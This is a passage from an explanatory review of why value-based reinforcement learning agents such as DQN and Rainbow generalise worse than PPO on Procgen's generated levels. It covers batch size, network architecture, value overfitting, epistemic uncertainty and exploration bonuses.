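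Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the diversity of the levels made the agent's updates too noisy. By default, Rainbow updates its network once every four game steps, using the average correction from 32 stored moves. In a single Atari game, most of those moves come from similar scenes. On Procgen's full range of levels, nearly every episode is a new level, so the 32 moves may come from 32 different levels. A correction that helps the agent jump a saw in one level may be wrong for a chasm in another. The average correction then varies a lot between batches, and successive updates push the network in different directions.

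The noise in an update falls with the square root of the number of independent moves it averages over. Performance improved greatly when Cobbe and colleagues ran eight workers in parallel, each with 64 games of its own, and averaged their corrections before changing the shared weights. Each update then used 256 moves instead of 32, which would cut the noise to about a third if the moves were independent.

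They next made the batches 16 times larger, at 4,096 moves each, updated the network a sixteenth as often, and quadrupled the learning rate, mainly to save time. They report that this did not harm performance, but do not report a gain. If noise had still been the main obstacle, such large batches should have helped, unless having fewer updates cancelled the benefit.

Rainbow trained on each stored move about eight times on average both before and after these changes, so the improvement did not come from reusing data more. It could have come from more varied data, because eight workers play 512 games at once instead of 64. Cobbe and colleagues tested their explanation only by making the changes, so their results cannot show whether the improvement came from lower noise or more varied data.

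Even with the better settings, PPO performed much more consistently across the 16 games, although Rainbow did significantly better in several of them. Cobbe and colleagues could not diagnose the instability behind Rainbow's low scores in the others. PPO also had an advantage because they had tuned it for Procgen, while Rainbow's settings came from Atari with a few changes.

### The size of the network

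Rainbow already used the larger IMPALA network when it failed with its default settings, so a small network cannot explain the failure. An ordinary DQN would also be held back by its small network, since the 2015 DQN network barely learned Procgen even when trained with PPO. Cobbe and colleagues tried different batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data, and found no obvious gains.

The IMPALA network is deeper and uses residual blocks, which make deep networks easier to train by adding each block's input to its output. Larger versions of the network helped more in some games than in others.

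Clark and colleagues measured the network's effect on a value-based agent, though on Atari rather than Procgen. Their agent, Beyond The Rainbow (BTR), adds six components to Rainbow, including an IMPALA network with twice the usual number of channels. They removed one component at a time and tested the result on five games. The IMPALA network had the largest effect, raising the interquartile mean (IQM) by 142 per cent. Rainbow with an IMPALA network scored 6.3 on these games, compared with 7.7 for the full agent.

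*Gotta Learn Fast* tested Rainbow on multiple Sonic levels with its Atari architecture and most of its settings, rather than a larger network. Cobbe and colleagues note that agents struggled to generalise from the few training levels in that benchmark, which made progress hard to measure. A low score for Rainbow there could be due to the network, the number of levels or the learning rule.

### Improvements that worked on Atari

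Some of the additions that improved DQN on Atari did not help on Procgen, and Ehrenberg and colleagues concluded that some research had overfitted to tasks without much diversity. Researchers can overfit to a benchmark by keeping whatever changes raise scores on it.

Prioritised replay had one of the strongest records on Atari. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) reports that adding it to DQN improved the score on 41 of 49 games, raised the median normalised score from 48 to 106 per cent, and made learning about twice as fast overall.

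The value of prioritised replay and the dueling network is less clear on Procgen. Jiang and colleagues took their settings for value-based agents from Ehrenberg and colleagues, and these settings keep three-step returns but leave out both techniques. This suggests that neither was worth keeping, although it does not show how much either helped or hurt.

One possible reason is that prioritised replay samples transitions with large prediction errors more often, on the assumption that the network has more to learn from them. If two levels look alike but offer different rewards, the error may stay large however long the network trains. The agent would then keep replaying moves whose value it cannot predict.

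Other researchers have kept prioritised replay. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ran Rainbow on all of Procgen with only the three of its six techniques that it calls the most significant: distributional learning, prioritised replay and multi-step returns. Clark and colleagues kept prioritised replay in BTR but reduced how much the size of an error influences which moves the agent replays.

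### One level at a time

Jiang and colleagues ran two controls to find out why value-based agents do worse than policy-gradient agents on Procgen. The first tested whether DQN learns each level more slowly, since that shortfall could add up over 200 levels.

They trained DQN and PPO on a single level of each game and compared their average scores over the ten games where both agents scored above 0.5, with three runs each. The averages were close, and DQN usually learned slightly faster. They concluded that slow learning on individual levels was not a major cause of the difference.

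This control leaves out the games in which either agent scored 0.5 or less, which may include those where DQN is weakest. Both agents could also have succeeded by memorising a route through their one level. The result shows that Q-learning can fit one level, but not how well it works when the same weights must handle many levels.

The other control tested whether DQN performs worse because its input doesn't identify the level. A DQN's targets are reliable only if the next screen contains everything that matters for the future. PPO relies more on the rewards it receives during an episode, so hidden differences between levels may harm it less. Jiang and colleagues therefore encoded the identity of the current training level as 64 numbers and fed them into the last layers of the DQN.

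Given the number of the level it was playing, the network could in theory treat the 200 levels as separate tasks and do as well on each as an agent trained on that level alone. But the level numbers did not improve its performance, even on the training levels. Jiang and colleagues concluded that not knowing which level is being played may not be the main obstacle to training. They did not expect the numbers to help on new levels, because a level's number is unrelated to its contents.

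The result does not rule out interference between levels. The level's identity entered the network only near the output, so all 200 levels still shared the layers that process the image, and an update for one level could disturb features used for another. Knowing the level also does not help an agent find rewards it has never reached, and Jiang and colleagues think training remains difficult without better exploration.

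Too little training cannot explain the difference from PPO either, because both agents get the same number of steps per level and PPO learns most of the games with that many.

Progress on the training levels would probably help on new ones too. Jiang and colleagues compared the training and test scores of seven algorithms in each game. In many games, algorithms with higher training scores also scored higher on unseen levels, by almost the same amount. But all seven were based on PPO, and Jiang and colleagues expect value-based methods to show a different pattern.

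### Value-based agents that do better

BTR improves on Rainbow by using better components, without a larger network. It adds spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights so that the layer does not greatly magnify small differences in its input. It also uses implicit quantile networks, which predict the distribution of returns without a fixed range, so BTR does not need the return limits that Rainbow required for each game. On 60 Atari games, BTR reached a human-normalised IQM of 7.4, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow.

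On Procgen, Clark and colleagues compared BTR with a Rainbow agent whose IMPALA network had four times the usual number of channels. BTR's network had twice the usual number, and so roughly a quarter as many weights as Rainbow's. BTR scored higher on average over five runs of 200 million frames, and it trained in 8 hours instead of 41. Clark and colleagues did not design BTR for generated levels and say that it does not compete with the best methods on Procgen. They tested the effect of removing components only on Atari, so it is unclear which ones helped on Procgen.

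A larger network and more reuse of data may help as well. In 2021, Ankesh Anand and others at DeepMind included a Q-learning agent as a control in a study of MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The Q-learning agent had ten residual blocks, trained on batches of 1,024 moves, and used each stored move about 20 times. It also predicted the next reward separately, as MuZero does, so it was not a plain DQN. It did well enough on Procgen to surprise researchers who had worked on PPO, because the winning entries in an earlier Procgen competition had all built on policy-gradient methods. One of the study's researchers guessed that the larger network and heavier reuse mattered most.

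The most direct recent comparison with PPO comes from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. It reports normalised scores on unseen levels after training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps:

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The medians are nearly equal, so much of the advantage comes from how scores are spread across the games. The PPO scores are the ones Cobbe and colleagues published, so the PPO baseline is well tuned but not recent.

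The stabilised agent makes three changes, each aimed at a different source of instability. The first source is a feedback loop. Suppose the agent moves up and scores a point. The update raises the estimated value of moving up on that screen and, because the next screen looks similar, on the next screen too. The next target may then use that inflated value, which raises the first estimate again. If the loop continued on one move with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate would approach 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100.

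The evidence for this loop comes from the Atari game Alien, where the highest-valued next action was often the same as the action just taken. A sensible policy would also repeat actions in a game where the player keeps moving along corridors, so this repetition alone does not prove that the values were inflated. The agent breaks the loop by constraining the targets for moves that earned a reward.

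The second change is to average several networks, which reduces random errors in the Q-values. The third is to reset parts of the network when a few of its weights grow much larger than the rest. This growth was more common when the agent reused its data more, and a reuse rate that helped in one game could hurt in another. Heavy reuse may therefore suit some value-based agents less well than it seemed to suit the one in the MuZero study.

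In tests on four Atari games, larger ensembles generally improved performance, but the constraint on targets and the resets each gave a clear improvement only in Alien. The paper reports no such tests on Procgen, but if the same holds there, most of the advantage probably comes from averaging.

### The games that remain difficult

Value-based agents struggle in similar games across studies. Jiang and colleagues found that their value-based agents, including EDE, did much worse than policy-gradient methods in Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner. The stabilised agent also had a smaller advantage in Chaser, Heist and Maze. The stabilised agent and EDE both did especially well in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot.

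Jiang and colleagues suggest that the four difficult games require planning over a long horizon. The paper on the stabilised agent attributes the difficulty to sparse rewards and long delays. These explanations fit Maze, where the only reward is the cheese, and Heist, where the agent must collect keys and open locks before it can take the gem. They fit Chaser and Miner less well, because the agent gets a small reward for each orb it collects in Chaser and each diamond in Miner.

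The same maze-building algorithm generates the layouts of Chaser, Heist and Maze. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action may get stuck moving back and forth in a maze, much as Keshari suggested for PPO agents in Miner, but none of these studies tested this.

The training scores show more than one kind of failure across the four games. In Miner, EDE learned almost nothing on its training levels, while PPO did learn. EDE also trailed PPO in training in Chaser (2.2 against 4.1) and Maze (5.7 against 9.1). In Heist, the two agents scored almost the same in training, 7.2 for EDE and 7.1 for PPO, and EDE fell behind only on unseen levels, where it scored 1.5 and PPO scored 2.5. An agent that cannot see the screen scores 3.5, so both agents failed to transfer what they learned in Heist to new levels.

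PPO also does poorly on some games. In Dodgeball, it scored 1.6 on unseen levels, barely above the 1.5 of an agent that cannot see, while EDE scored 13.3.

### Small differences between Q-values

Mazes may be hard for value-based agents because the correct Q-values of different moves are close together. Suppose the cheese in Maze is worth 10 points and the agent will reach it after a delay of 30 moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the right move is worth 10 × 0.99³⁰ = 7.40. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves, one to go and one to come back, so it is worth 7.25. An error of about 2 per cent in either estimate can reverse the ranking.

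Even random errors that average out to zero can therefore cause bad moves. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* makes this general argument and adds that bad moves change the data the agent collects, so the errors affect later training. The argument could also explain the result of the single-level control. A network that trains on one level can learn that level's values very precisely, but it may not reach the same precision on 200 levels at once. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the size of the errors, so this explanation is untested.

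With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 moves away is worth less than 1 per cent of its face value, so the agent has almost no reason to seek it. With 0.999, the same reward keeps about 61 per cent of its value, but a wrong step in the maze example reduces the discounted return by only 0.2 per cent, so a DQN would need much more accurate estimates to choose correctly.

Clark and colleagues found that BTR widens the differences between action values, which makes estimation errors less harmful. They used a discount factor of 0.997, because lower ones can make it optimal for an agent to give up some of its total score. Cobbe and colleagues used 0.99 for Rainbow and 0.999 for PPO. The higher discount factor may be part of why the long-horizon games suited PPO, but Cobbe's team did not test either algorithm with the other's discount factor.

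### Settings, architecture and the learning rule

The main training settings differ widely between these agents. The figures below count all parallel workers together.

| Agent | Moves averaged per update | Game steps per update | Uses of each move | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, default settings | 32 | 4 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Rainbow, final settings of Cobbe and colleagues | 4,096 | 512 | 8 | 0.99 |
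| DQN and QR-DQN of Jiang and colleagues | 512 | 64 | 8 | 0.99 |
| BTR | 256 | 64 | 4 | 0.997 |
| PPO, Cobbe and colleagues | 8,192 | about 2,700 | 3 | 0.999 |

The BTR settings are the general ones Clark and colleagues describe, and the PPO figures are for the hard setting. Every value-based agent that learned to play a good part of Procgen averaged each update over at least 256 moves, which supports the suspicion that 32 were too few. Above 256, batch size does not predict the results, since BTR used a sixteenth as many moves per update as the improved Rainbow and still scored higher.

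Rainbow's near-total failure therefore came mostly from its settings. Cobbe and colleagues fixed much of it without changing the learning rule, and the adjusted agent beat PPO in several games. The original DQN would also be held back by its small network.

The difference in consistency is harder to attribute to settings, because it appears in agents from separate research groups, with different batch sizes and additions, and mostly in similar games. Unequal tuning could account for some of it. For example, Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE's own settings only on BigFish, while one of the policy-gradient agents they compared it with had its settings tuned for each game. But tuning is unlikely to explain why EDE learned almost nothing in Miner, where value-based learning itself probably has some weakness.

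Architecture can matter more than the choice between policy-gradient methods and Q-learning. Jesson and Jiang gave their policy-gradient agent a larger network and extra screens, which raised its IQM by more than twice the margin by which the stabilised Q-learning agent beat PPO. Their agent scores well above the stabilised Q-learning agent, but a fairer comparison would use a Q-learning agent with the same network and 16 screens.

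## Levels that look alike but have different values

A value-based agent has to predict how much reward is still to come, but the screen does not always show enough information to do so. In many Procgen games, the screen shows only part of the level, so the agent cannot tell from the opening screen how long the level is. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that networks compensate by learning to recognise individual levels, which makes them play worse on new ones. Jiang and colleagues call this problem value overfitting.

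### Two levels of Ninja

In Ninja, the player runs and jumps towards a goal that always lies to the right and is worth 10 points. Raileanu and Fergus compare two training levels whose opening screens have the same arrangement of platform and bombs, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. Moving right is the best action in both. Their PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With their discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens are worth

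black: 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76  and  blue: 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51

With a discount factor of 0.99, which Jiang and colleagues used for their DQN, the values are 7.86 and 6.05, so the difference grows from 0.25 to 1.81.

A network that ignored the background would have to give both openings the same value and would be wrong about at least one. A network that uses the background can reduce its error by learning that black backgrounds go with higher values. That happens to be true of these two levels, but the background of a new level is unrelated to its length. The policy does not need the background, because the right move is the same in both levels.

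PPO agents that learn from pixels usually use one network to produce both the action probabilities and the value estimate. Features the network learns for predicting values therefore also affect its choice of actions, and some of them may be meaningless on a new level.

### Signs that agents learn the length of each level

In Ninja, the true value rises steadily as the player approaches the goal. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted values that rose in almost a straight line during each level, which required it to tell how many steps remained. A PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels played unseen levels well, but its predictions did not follow this line. Raileanu and Fergus found the same difference in CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

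They also trained PPO on six training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen levels but predicted values less accurately. This is surprising, because on a single level, agents that predict values more accurately usually play better. The result is consistent with accurate values coming from memorised levels, but it does not show that memorisation harmed the policy. A network of fixed size has more to fit when it trains on more levels, so its value error would probably rise even if memorisation did no harm. Training on more levels can also improve play for other reasons.

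A more direct test involved redrawing 1,000 screens with ten different backgrounds each. The internal features and predicted values of the PPO agent trained on 200 levels changed more than those of agents with separate policy and value networks, but the changes in action probabilities did not differ significantly between the agents. Raileanu and Fergus point out that several actions in these games have the same effect, which makes the comparison of probabilities unreliable. The test shows that backgrounds affect the features and values, but it does not show that they affect the moves.

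### Separate networks for policy and value

Training separate networks for the policy and the values is not enough to fix this. Cobbe and others had earlier found that it made training much worse, with no sign of progress on many games. Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to the policy's own training signal, which is sparse and noisy, so a policy network also needs a steadier signal to learn useful features.

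Researchers replaced the value with the advantage, which is the expected gain or loss from taking a particular action instead of following the current policy. With a discount factor of 0.999, wasting one step at the start of Ninja has an advantage of −0.0098 on the black level and −0.0095 on the blue one. The values of the two levels differ by 0.25, but these advantages differ by only 0.0003, so a network can predict them without distinguishing the levels.

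Their agent, DAAC, uses one network for the policy, which also predicts advantages, and a separate network for the value function. The value network can memorise levels without affecting the policy's features. On the 200 easy training levels of Procgen, with 25 million steps and ten runs per game, DAAC averaged 131 per cent of PPO's score in training and 162 per cent on unseen levels. A second version, IDAAC, also trained the policy network so that its features would not reveal which of two screens came first in an episode. It reached 164 per cent on unseen levels, but that gain is too small to matter given a standard deviation of about 6.

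Calculated from the average score in each game, about 60 per cent of DAAC's gain on unseen levels comes from BigFish and Plunder. The games also differ in whether the gain looks like less overfitting:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, unseen | DAAC, training | DAAC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
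| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Separate networks appear to do more than prevent overfitting, which alone would mainly raise scores on unseen levels. BigFish comes closest to that pattern, since its generalisation gap fell from 5.5 to 2.3 while scores rose. In Plunder, Climber and even Ninja, the game Raileanu and Fergus use to explain the problem, DAAC improved on unseen levels but more so in training, so the gap widened. In Maze, the gap narrowed only because DAAC did worse in training.

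Two further comparisons suggest that the choice of training signal matters. DAAC did better on unseen levels than an agent with separate networks whose policy network still predicted values, and better than an agent with one network that predicted both values and advantages. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical argument for why advantages work better. They expect the method to help most where agents see only part of a level, have to reach a goal and face levels of different lengths.

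*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC outside games, for an agent that picks optimisation algorithms during a run. The agent's return depends strongly on how much of the run remains.

### Measuring what each network learns

The argument depends on values needing more level-specific information than actions do. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* by measuring what the actor (the part that chooses actions) and the critic (the part that estimates values) had learned. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between an agent's features and the training level is high if the features make it easy to tell which level the agent is in.

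An assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones illustrates the difference between choosing an action and predicting future reward. To choose correctly, the inspector needs to know only whether the current part is faulty. To predict the total reward still to come, the inspector also needs to know how many parts are left, which differs between levels and doesn't help in deciding about the current part.

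The results on Procgen fit this account. Compared with a shared PPO network, a separate actor contained 20 per cent less information about the level and a separate critic 35 per cent more. Garcin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the generalisation gap. The limit grows with the square root of the actor's information about the level, so a 20 per cent cut in that information lowers it by about 11 per cent. A separated agent also outperformed a shared one with four times as many weights.

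Other results complicate the explanation. The separate actor contained 37 per cent more information about values than the shared network did, although it was not trained to predict them. Garcin and colleagues attribute this mostly to the data. The critic's estimates steer the policy towards situations that are informative about value, so the actor's training data contain more of that information. The actor extracted about the same share of it as before, roughly 90 per cent.

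Garcin and colleagues found that predicting advantages made no noticeable difference to performance, and that PPO did better in both training and testing with separate actor and critic networks even without that prediction. This contradicts the earlier finding that separating the networks alone fails. The reason may partly be that they gave the critic nine passes over each batch of data and the actor only one, the setting that Raileanu and Fergus had found best for DAAC.

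The strongest counterexample is phasic policy gradient (PPG), which regularly trains the policy network to predict values. PPG's actor kept about 76 per cent of the level information available on the screen, compared with 52 per cent for the separate PPO actor. Yet PPG averaged 152 per cent of PPO's score on unseen levels in the comparison by Raileanu and Fergus. Garcin and colleagues conclude that learning values can help an actor if it learns them from large, varied batches, which favour knowledge that applies across levels.

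The study therefore supports the claim that critics learn more about individual levels, but learning values does not always harm the policy. Garcin and colleagues studied only on-policy algorithms, which train on recent play. A DQN's replay buffer already supplies varied batches, so value learning might do less harm in a DQN than in PPO, though they did not test this.

### Why a DQN cannot use this remedy

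DAAC trains separate policy and value networks and can discard the value network after training. A DQN has no separate policy, so anything that distorts its values can also change the actions it chooses. Jiang and colleagues therefore rule out separate networks as a remedy for value-based methods.

The Ninja levels show that a DQN's training loss is a poor measure of whether it can choose the right action. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving right has a value of 7.86 on the black level and wasting a step has a value of 7.78. On the blue level, the values are 6.05 and 5.99. A network that gave each action its average value across the two levels would choose correctly on both, with a mean squared error of about 0.8. A network that predicted each level's average value correctly but gave both actions the same Q-value would have an error of about 0.001, several hundred times lower, and would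 have no basis for choosing between them.

A new background can change which action the agent chooses if it shifts one action's estimated value slightly more than another's. On the black level, a difference of 0.08 is enough. Rainbow's dueling network estimates state values and advantages separately, but both estimates normally rely on the same image-processing layers, so those layers still have to support accurate values.

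Jiang and colleagues use distributional learning to reduce the pressure to memorise levels. A network that predicts a distribution of returns can represent the Ninja opening as worth 7.86 half the time and 6.05 the other half, and so fit both levels without using the background. QR-DQN, which works this way, did better than DQN on Procgen. Some pressure to memorise remains, because a network that can tell the levels apart can make sharper predictions and get a lower loss.

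Value overfitting also cannot explain every failure. It is a weak explanation for poor training scores, since giving a DQN the level's identity did not raise them. Kenton and colleagues did not discount rewards in their gridworlds, so differences in length between levels cannot explain why the DQN walked into lava there.

### When a visible game is partly hidden

In Ninja, the missing information is off the screen. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that information can be hidden from an agent even when the screen contains everything it needs, because the agent has not seen enough levels to learn how to interpret the screen.

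They give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time. After training on a few zoos, it reads their maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy in training. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows is better in new zoos, but training gives the robot no reason to do so.

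Many worlds are consistent with the levels an agent has trained on, and the agent does not know which one is real. Ghosh and colleagues model a test episode as a game in which one of these worlds is drawn at random and stays hidden and fixed until the episode ends. They call this an epistemic POMDP, an MDP that is partially observed because the agent does not know which world it is in. If the agent's prior beliefs are correct, its expected score in this game equals its expected test score, so the best policy for the game is also the best policy for generalising. That policy usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which world the agent is in.

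### The guessing game

An image classification game demonstrates the problem. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten kinds it is. It loses a point for each wrong guess and has to guess again about the same picture, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty.

In one experiment, a DQN was trained to guess the labels of 10,000 pictures. Its replay buffer was filled in advance with every possible guess for every training picture, so that poor exploration could not affect the result. On new pictures, the DQN either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. Two variants did equally well in training but better on new pictures. One followed the DQN for its first guess and then guessed at random, and the other used a separately trained classifier to try the labels in order of probability.

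Suppose an agent looking at a new picture gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that these beliefs are accurate. Without a time limit, different strategies would need this many guesses:

| Strategy | Never correct | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | 40% | no finite average |
| The same, but pick a random label 5% of the time | 0% | 24.6 |
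| Pick a random label every time | 0% | 3.0 |
| Pick at random, with probabilities proportional to √0.6, √0.3 and √0.1 | 0% | 2.7 |
| Try the most likely label, then pick at random | 0% | 2.2 |
| Try the labels in order, without repeating any | 0% | 1.5 |

The last figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3. The square-root rule is the best strategy for an agent without memory. Such an agent needs an average of 1/π guesses to reach a label it picks with probability π, so it should pick unlikely labels more often than they are correct, but still less often than likely ones.

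The DQN gets stuck because a wrong guess doesn't change its Q-values. In training, the right label has a Q-value of 0. A wrong label has a Q-value of −1, because the Bellman equation uses the value of the best next guess, and the network has learned which guess that is for each training picture. For the new picture, averaging over the three beliefs gives Q-values of −0.4, −0.7 and −0.9. The agent chooses the first label, which has the highest value. If that guess is wrong, the picture stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice again. With the 20-guess limit, it loses an average of 8 points instead of the predicted 0.4.

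An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can get stuck, because it chooses the same action whenever it sees the same input. This is less of a problem in many video game levels, where most moves change the screen. But an agent that walks into a wall may see exactly the same screen again, and if its input doesn't include the move it just tried, it will walk into the wall again. The Procgen agents of Jiang and colleagues, for example, see only the current screen.

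Adding a fixed amount of randomness is a poor solution, as the second row of the table shows. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies with this kind of general-purpose randomness can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy. An agent should try alternatives when it is uncertain how to act on a level and be decisive otherwise, so the right amount of randomness depends on its uncertainty.

The best action under uncertainty may be wrong in every possible world. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds and two switches. In each world, one switch earns 1 point and the other loses 2 points, but which is which depends on the world. An agent without memory loses half a point on average by pressing either switch, so it should press neither, although in each world one of the switches is the best choice. Training on known levels would never teach it to press neither.

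### Tests on Procgen

The guessing game is an extreme case, since the agent learns nothing new from each picture except that it was wrong. To test the idea on richer games, Ghosh and colleagues built LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps the four policies similar, and the combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored well above PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on unseen levels fell below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP's did not.

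Four policies trained without the penalty improved on PPO but did not match LEEP, so averaging does not explain the whole gain. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples are a crude approximation of everything an agent might be uncertain about. They tested LEEP only with PPO. Averaging the Q-values of four DQNs would still produce one fixed ranking of actions for each screen, so the agent could still get stuck.

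Memory should help in theory, yet Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with and without it scored about the same on Procgen. This is probably because an agent that has mastered its training levels rarely needs to recover from a wrong guess there, so it has little reason to learn how. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the same model, notes that acting on uncertainty also lowers reward, because agents make their exploratory moves during the test itself.

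*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) raises a different objection to blaming poor generalisation on irrelevant visual details. In Maze, no adequate policy can ignore how the level looks, because the walls determine the route. Methods that teach an agent to ignore appearance therefore fail there. This fits DAAC's score of 5.5, which is the same as PPO's and barely above the 5 that an agent earns without seeing the screen.

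The paper's method, ExpGen, trains several agents to collect reward and another policy to explore. In a new level, the agent follows the reward-seeking agents when they agree and explores when they disagree, until it reaches a place where they may agree again. ExpGen solved 83 per cent of unseen mazes and 74 per cent of unseen Heist levels after training on 200 levels. Exploring generalised better than seeking reward, which the paper attributes to exploratory behaviour being harder to memorise.

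## Exploration: a five-by-five grid and an agent that seeks uncertainty

ExpGen explores at test time. Jiang and colleagues argue that exploring more during training also helps on new levels, even if the agent learns things that are useless on the training levels. They first tested this on a grid small enough for a table of Q-values, then built EDE, the value-based agent that did well in BigFish and failed in Miner.

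### Two corners of a grid

The grid has 25 squares, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. In training, every episode starts in the top left corner. The agent earns 2 points for reaching the top right corner, which ends the episode, and loses 0.04 points for every other move. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner, and everything else stays the same.

The best training route is four moves to the right, which scores 2 − 3 × 0.04 = 1.88. The best route from the test corner takes eight moves and scores 1.72. An agent with a bad table may walk into the edge of the grid repeatedly until the episode stops after 250 moves, losing 10 points.

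Jiang and colleagues trained one agent by Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. Once such an agent has found the route along the top row, its highest-valued moves keep it there. With ε = 0.1, it randomly moves down with probability 0.025 at each step, so the chance that its next four moves are all down is 0.025⁴, or about 4 in 10 million. It can also reach the bottom row by less direct routes, but it rarely does.

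Q-learning also spreads a reward slowly. When the agent first reaches the goal, only the table entry for its last move rises. Later visits raise the entries for earlier moves, one move at a time. For the test corner, the increase has to pass back through eight entries, most of them for squares the agent seldom visits. The table can therefore be accurate along the top row and almost useless at the bottom of the grid.

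### A bonus for rarely tried moves

A second agent used the same update but chose its training moves differently. It took the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t ÷ N(s, a))

where t is the number of moves so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has made move a in square s, and c sets the size of the bonus. The rule is a simple form of the upper confidence bound, or UCB, a method from research on choosing between gambles with unknown odds. The bonus shrinks as the agent repeats a move and grows slowly while it neglects one.

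Suppose the agent is in the training corner after 1,000 moves. It has gone right 300 times from there and down 10 times. The table correctly gives 1.35 for going right, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9. It gives 0.20 for going down, which is too low, since the true value is 1.02. With c = 45, the choice looks like this:

| Move | Q-value | Times tried | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
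| Right | 1.35 | 300 | 6.83 | 8.18 |
| Down | 0.20 | 10 | 37.40 | 37.60 |

The bonus makes the agent go down instead of right, so it learns more about the squares below. It would go right only if it had already tried going down about 220 times. The bonus is far larger than any return on this grid, so for most of training the agent is mainly evening out how often it has tried each action.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of ε and ten of c, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each, and reported the value of each parameter that gave the best test score. Both agents soon found the best route from the training corner. The agent with the bonus also found the best route from the test corner, with almost no variation between runs. The ε-greedy agent did far worse there and varied much more, even at its best setting of ε = 0.9, the highest they tried, which made nearly all its moves random.

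The comparison gives each agent the same number of episodes, but the number of moves can differ. An agent that goes straight to the goal makes four moves per episode, while one that wanders can make up to 250, so part of the bonus's advantage may come from extra practice. This matters because Jiang and colleagues define better generalisation as a higher test score after the same number of interactions.

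Results were similar on a seven-by-seven grid where the dynamics changed instead of the starting point. The agent trained without wind, but in the test wind had a 40 per cent chance of blowing it two squares off course. Test scores were lower and more variable for every method, since even a good agent could be unlucky.

A theoretical result by other researchers points the same way. Under certain assumptions, the number of steps that tabular Q-learning needs to bring every Q-value within an error e of the truth grows roughly in proportion to

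1 ÷ [ μ (1 − γ)⁵ e² ]

where μ is the share of steps the agent spends on the move it makes least often. If the agent makes its rarest move half as often, the bound doubles. This explains how an agent can play perfectly near its usual start while its values elsewhere are still wrong. The bound is a worst case, so it does not predict how long any particular agent will take.

### Learning from whole episodes

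Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple policy-gradient agent on the grid, again with a table. Its average test score and its variation between runs were both between those of the two Q-learning agents. This is surprising because it explored fairly crudely, by sampling moves from its own policy with a small reward for keeping them unpredictable.

They suspected that the advantage came from updating on whole episodes, so they tried Sarsa(λ), which learns Q-values and passes each error back to earlier moves. The parameter λ controls how far back the correction reaches. With λ and the discount factor both set to 0.9, each move receives 0.81 times as much correction as the one after it. When the agent first reaches the goal, by an eight-move route, the first move gets 0.81⁷, or about 23 per cent, of the last move's correction, whereas with one-step Q-learning it gets none.

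Sarsa(λ) with ε-greedy exploration beat both ε-greedy Q-learning and the policy-gradient agent, but it did worse than Q-learning with the bonus and varied much more between runs. Larger values of ε also improved Sarsa(λ), so updates that span more steps and better exploration seem to help separately. The longer updates may be one reason that PPO, which learns from stretches of play, copes better with many levels than a DQN does. The DQN and QR-DQN in the Procgen experiments used three-step returns, which pass a reward back only a little faster than one-step updates.

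### What the table rules out

The ε-greedy agent fails in the test only because it lacks good data about the squares it needs. Its values are stored in a table, so learning about one square cannot disturb another, and there is no background for a network to memorise. The agent also sees exactly which square it is in, so two situations that look alike never have different values. Better features, which most earlier work on generalisation had concentrated on, cannot fix a lack of data.

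The grid is a weak model of a new level, however, because the agent could have visited the test corner in training. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish reachable levels from unreachable ones, much as Witty and colleagues distinguished between states in Amidar. The test corner is reachable by this definition, so a memorised table is enough to pass the test. In Procgen, no sequence of moves turns one level's walls or background into another's, and *Explore-Go* treats all the test levels as unreachable.

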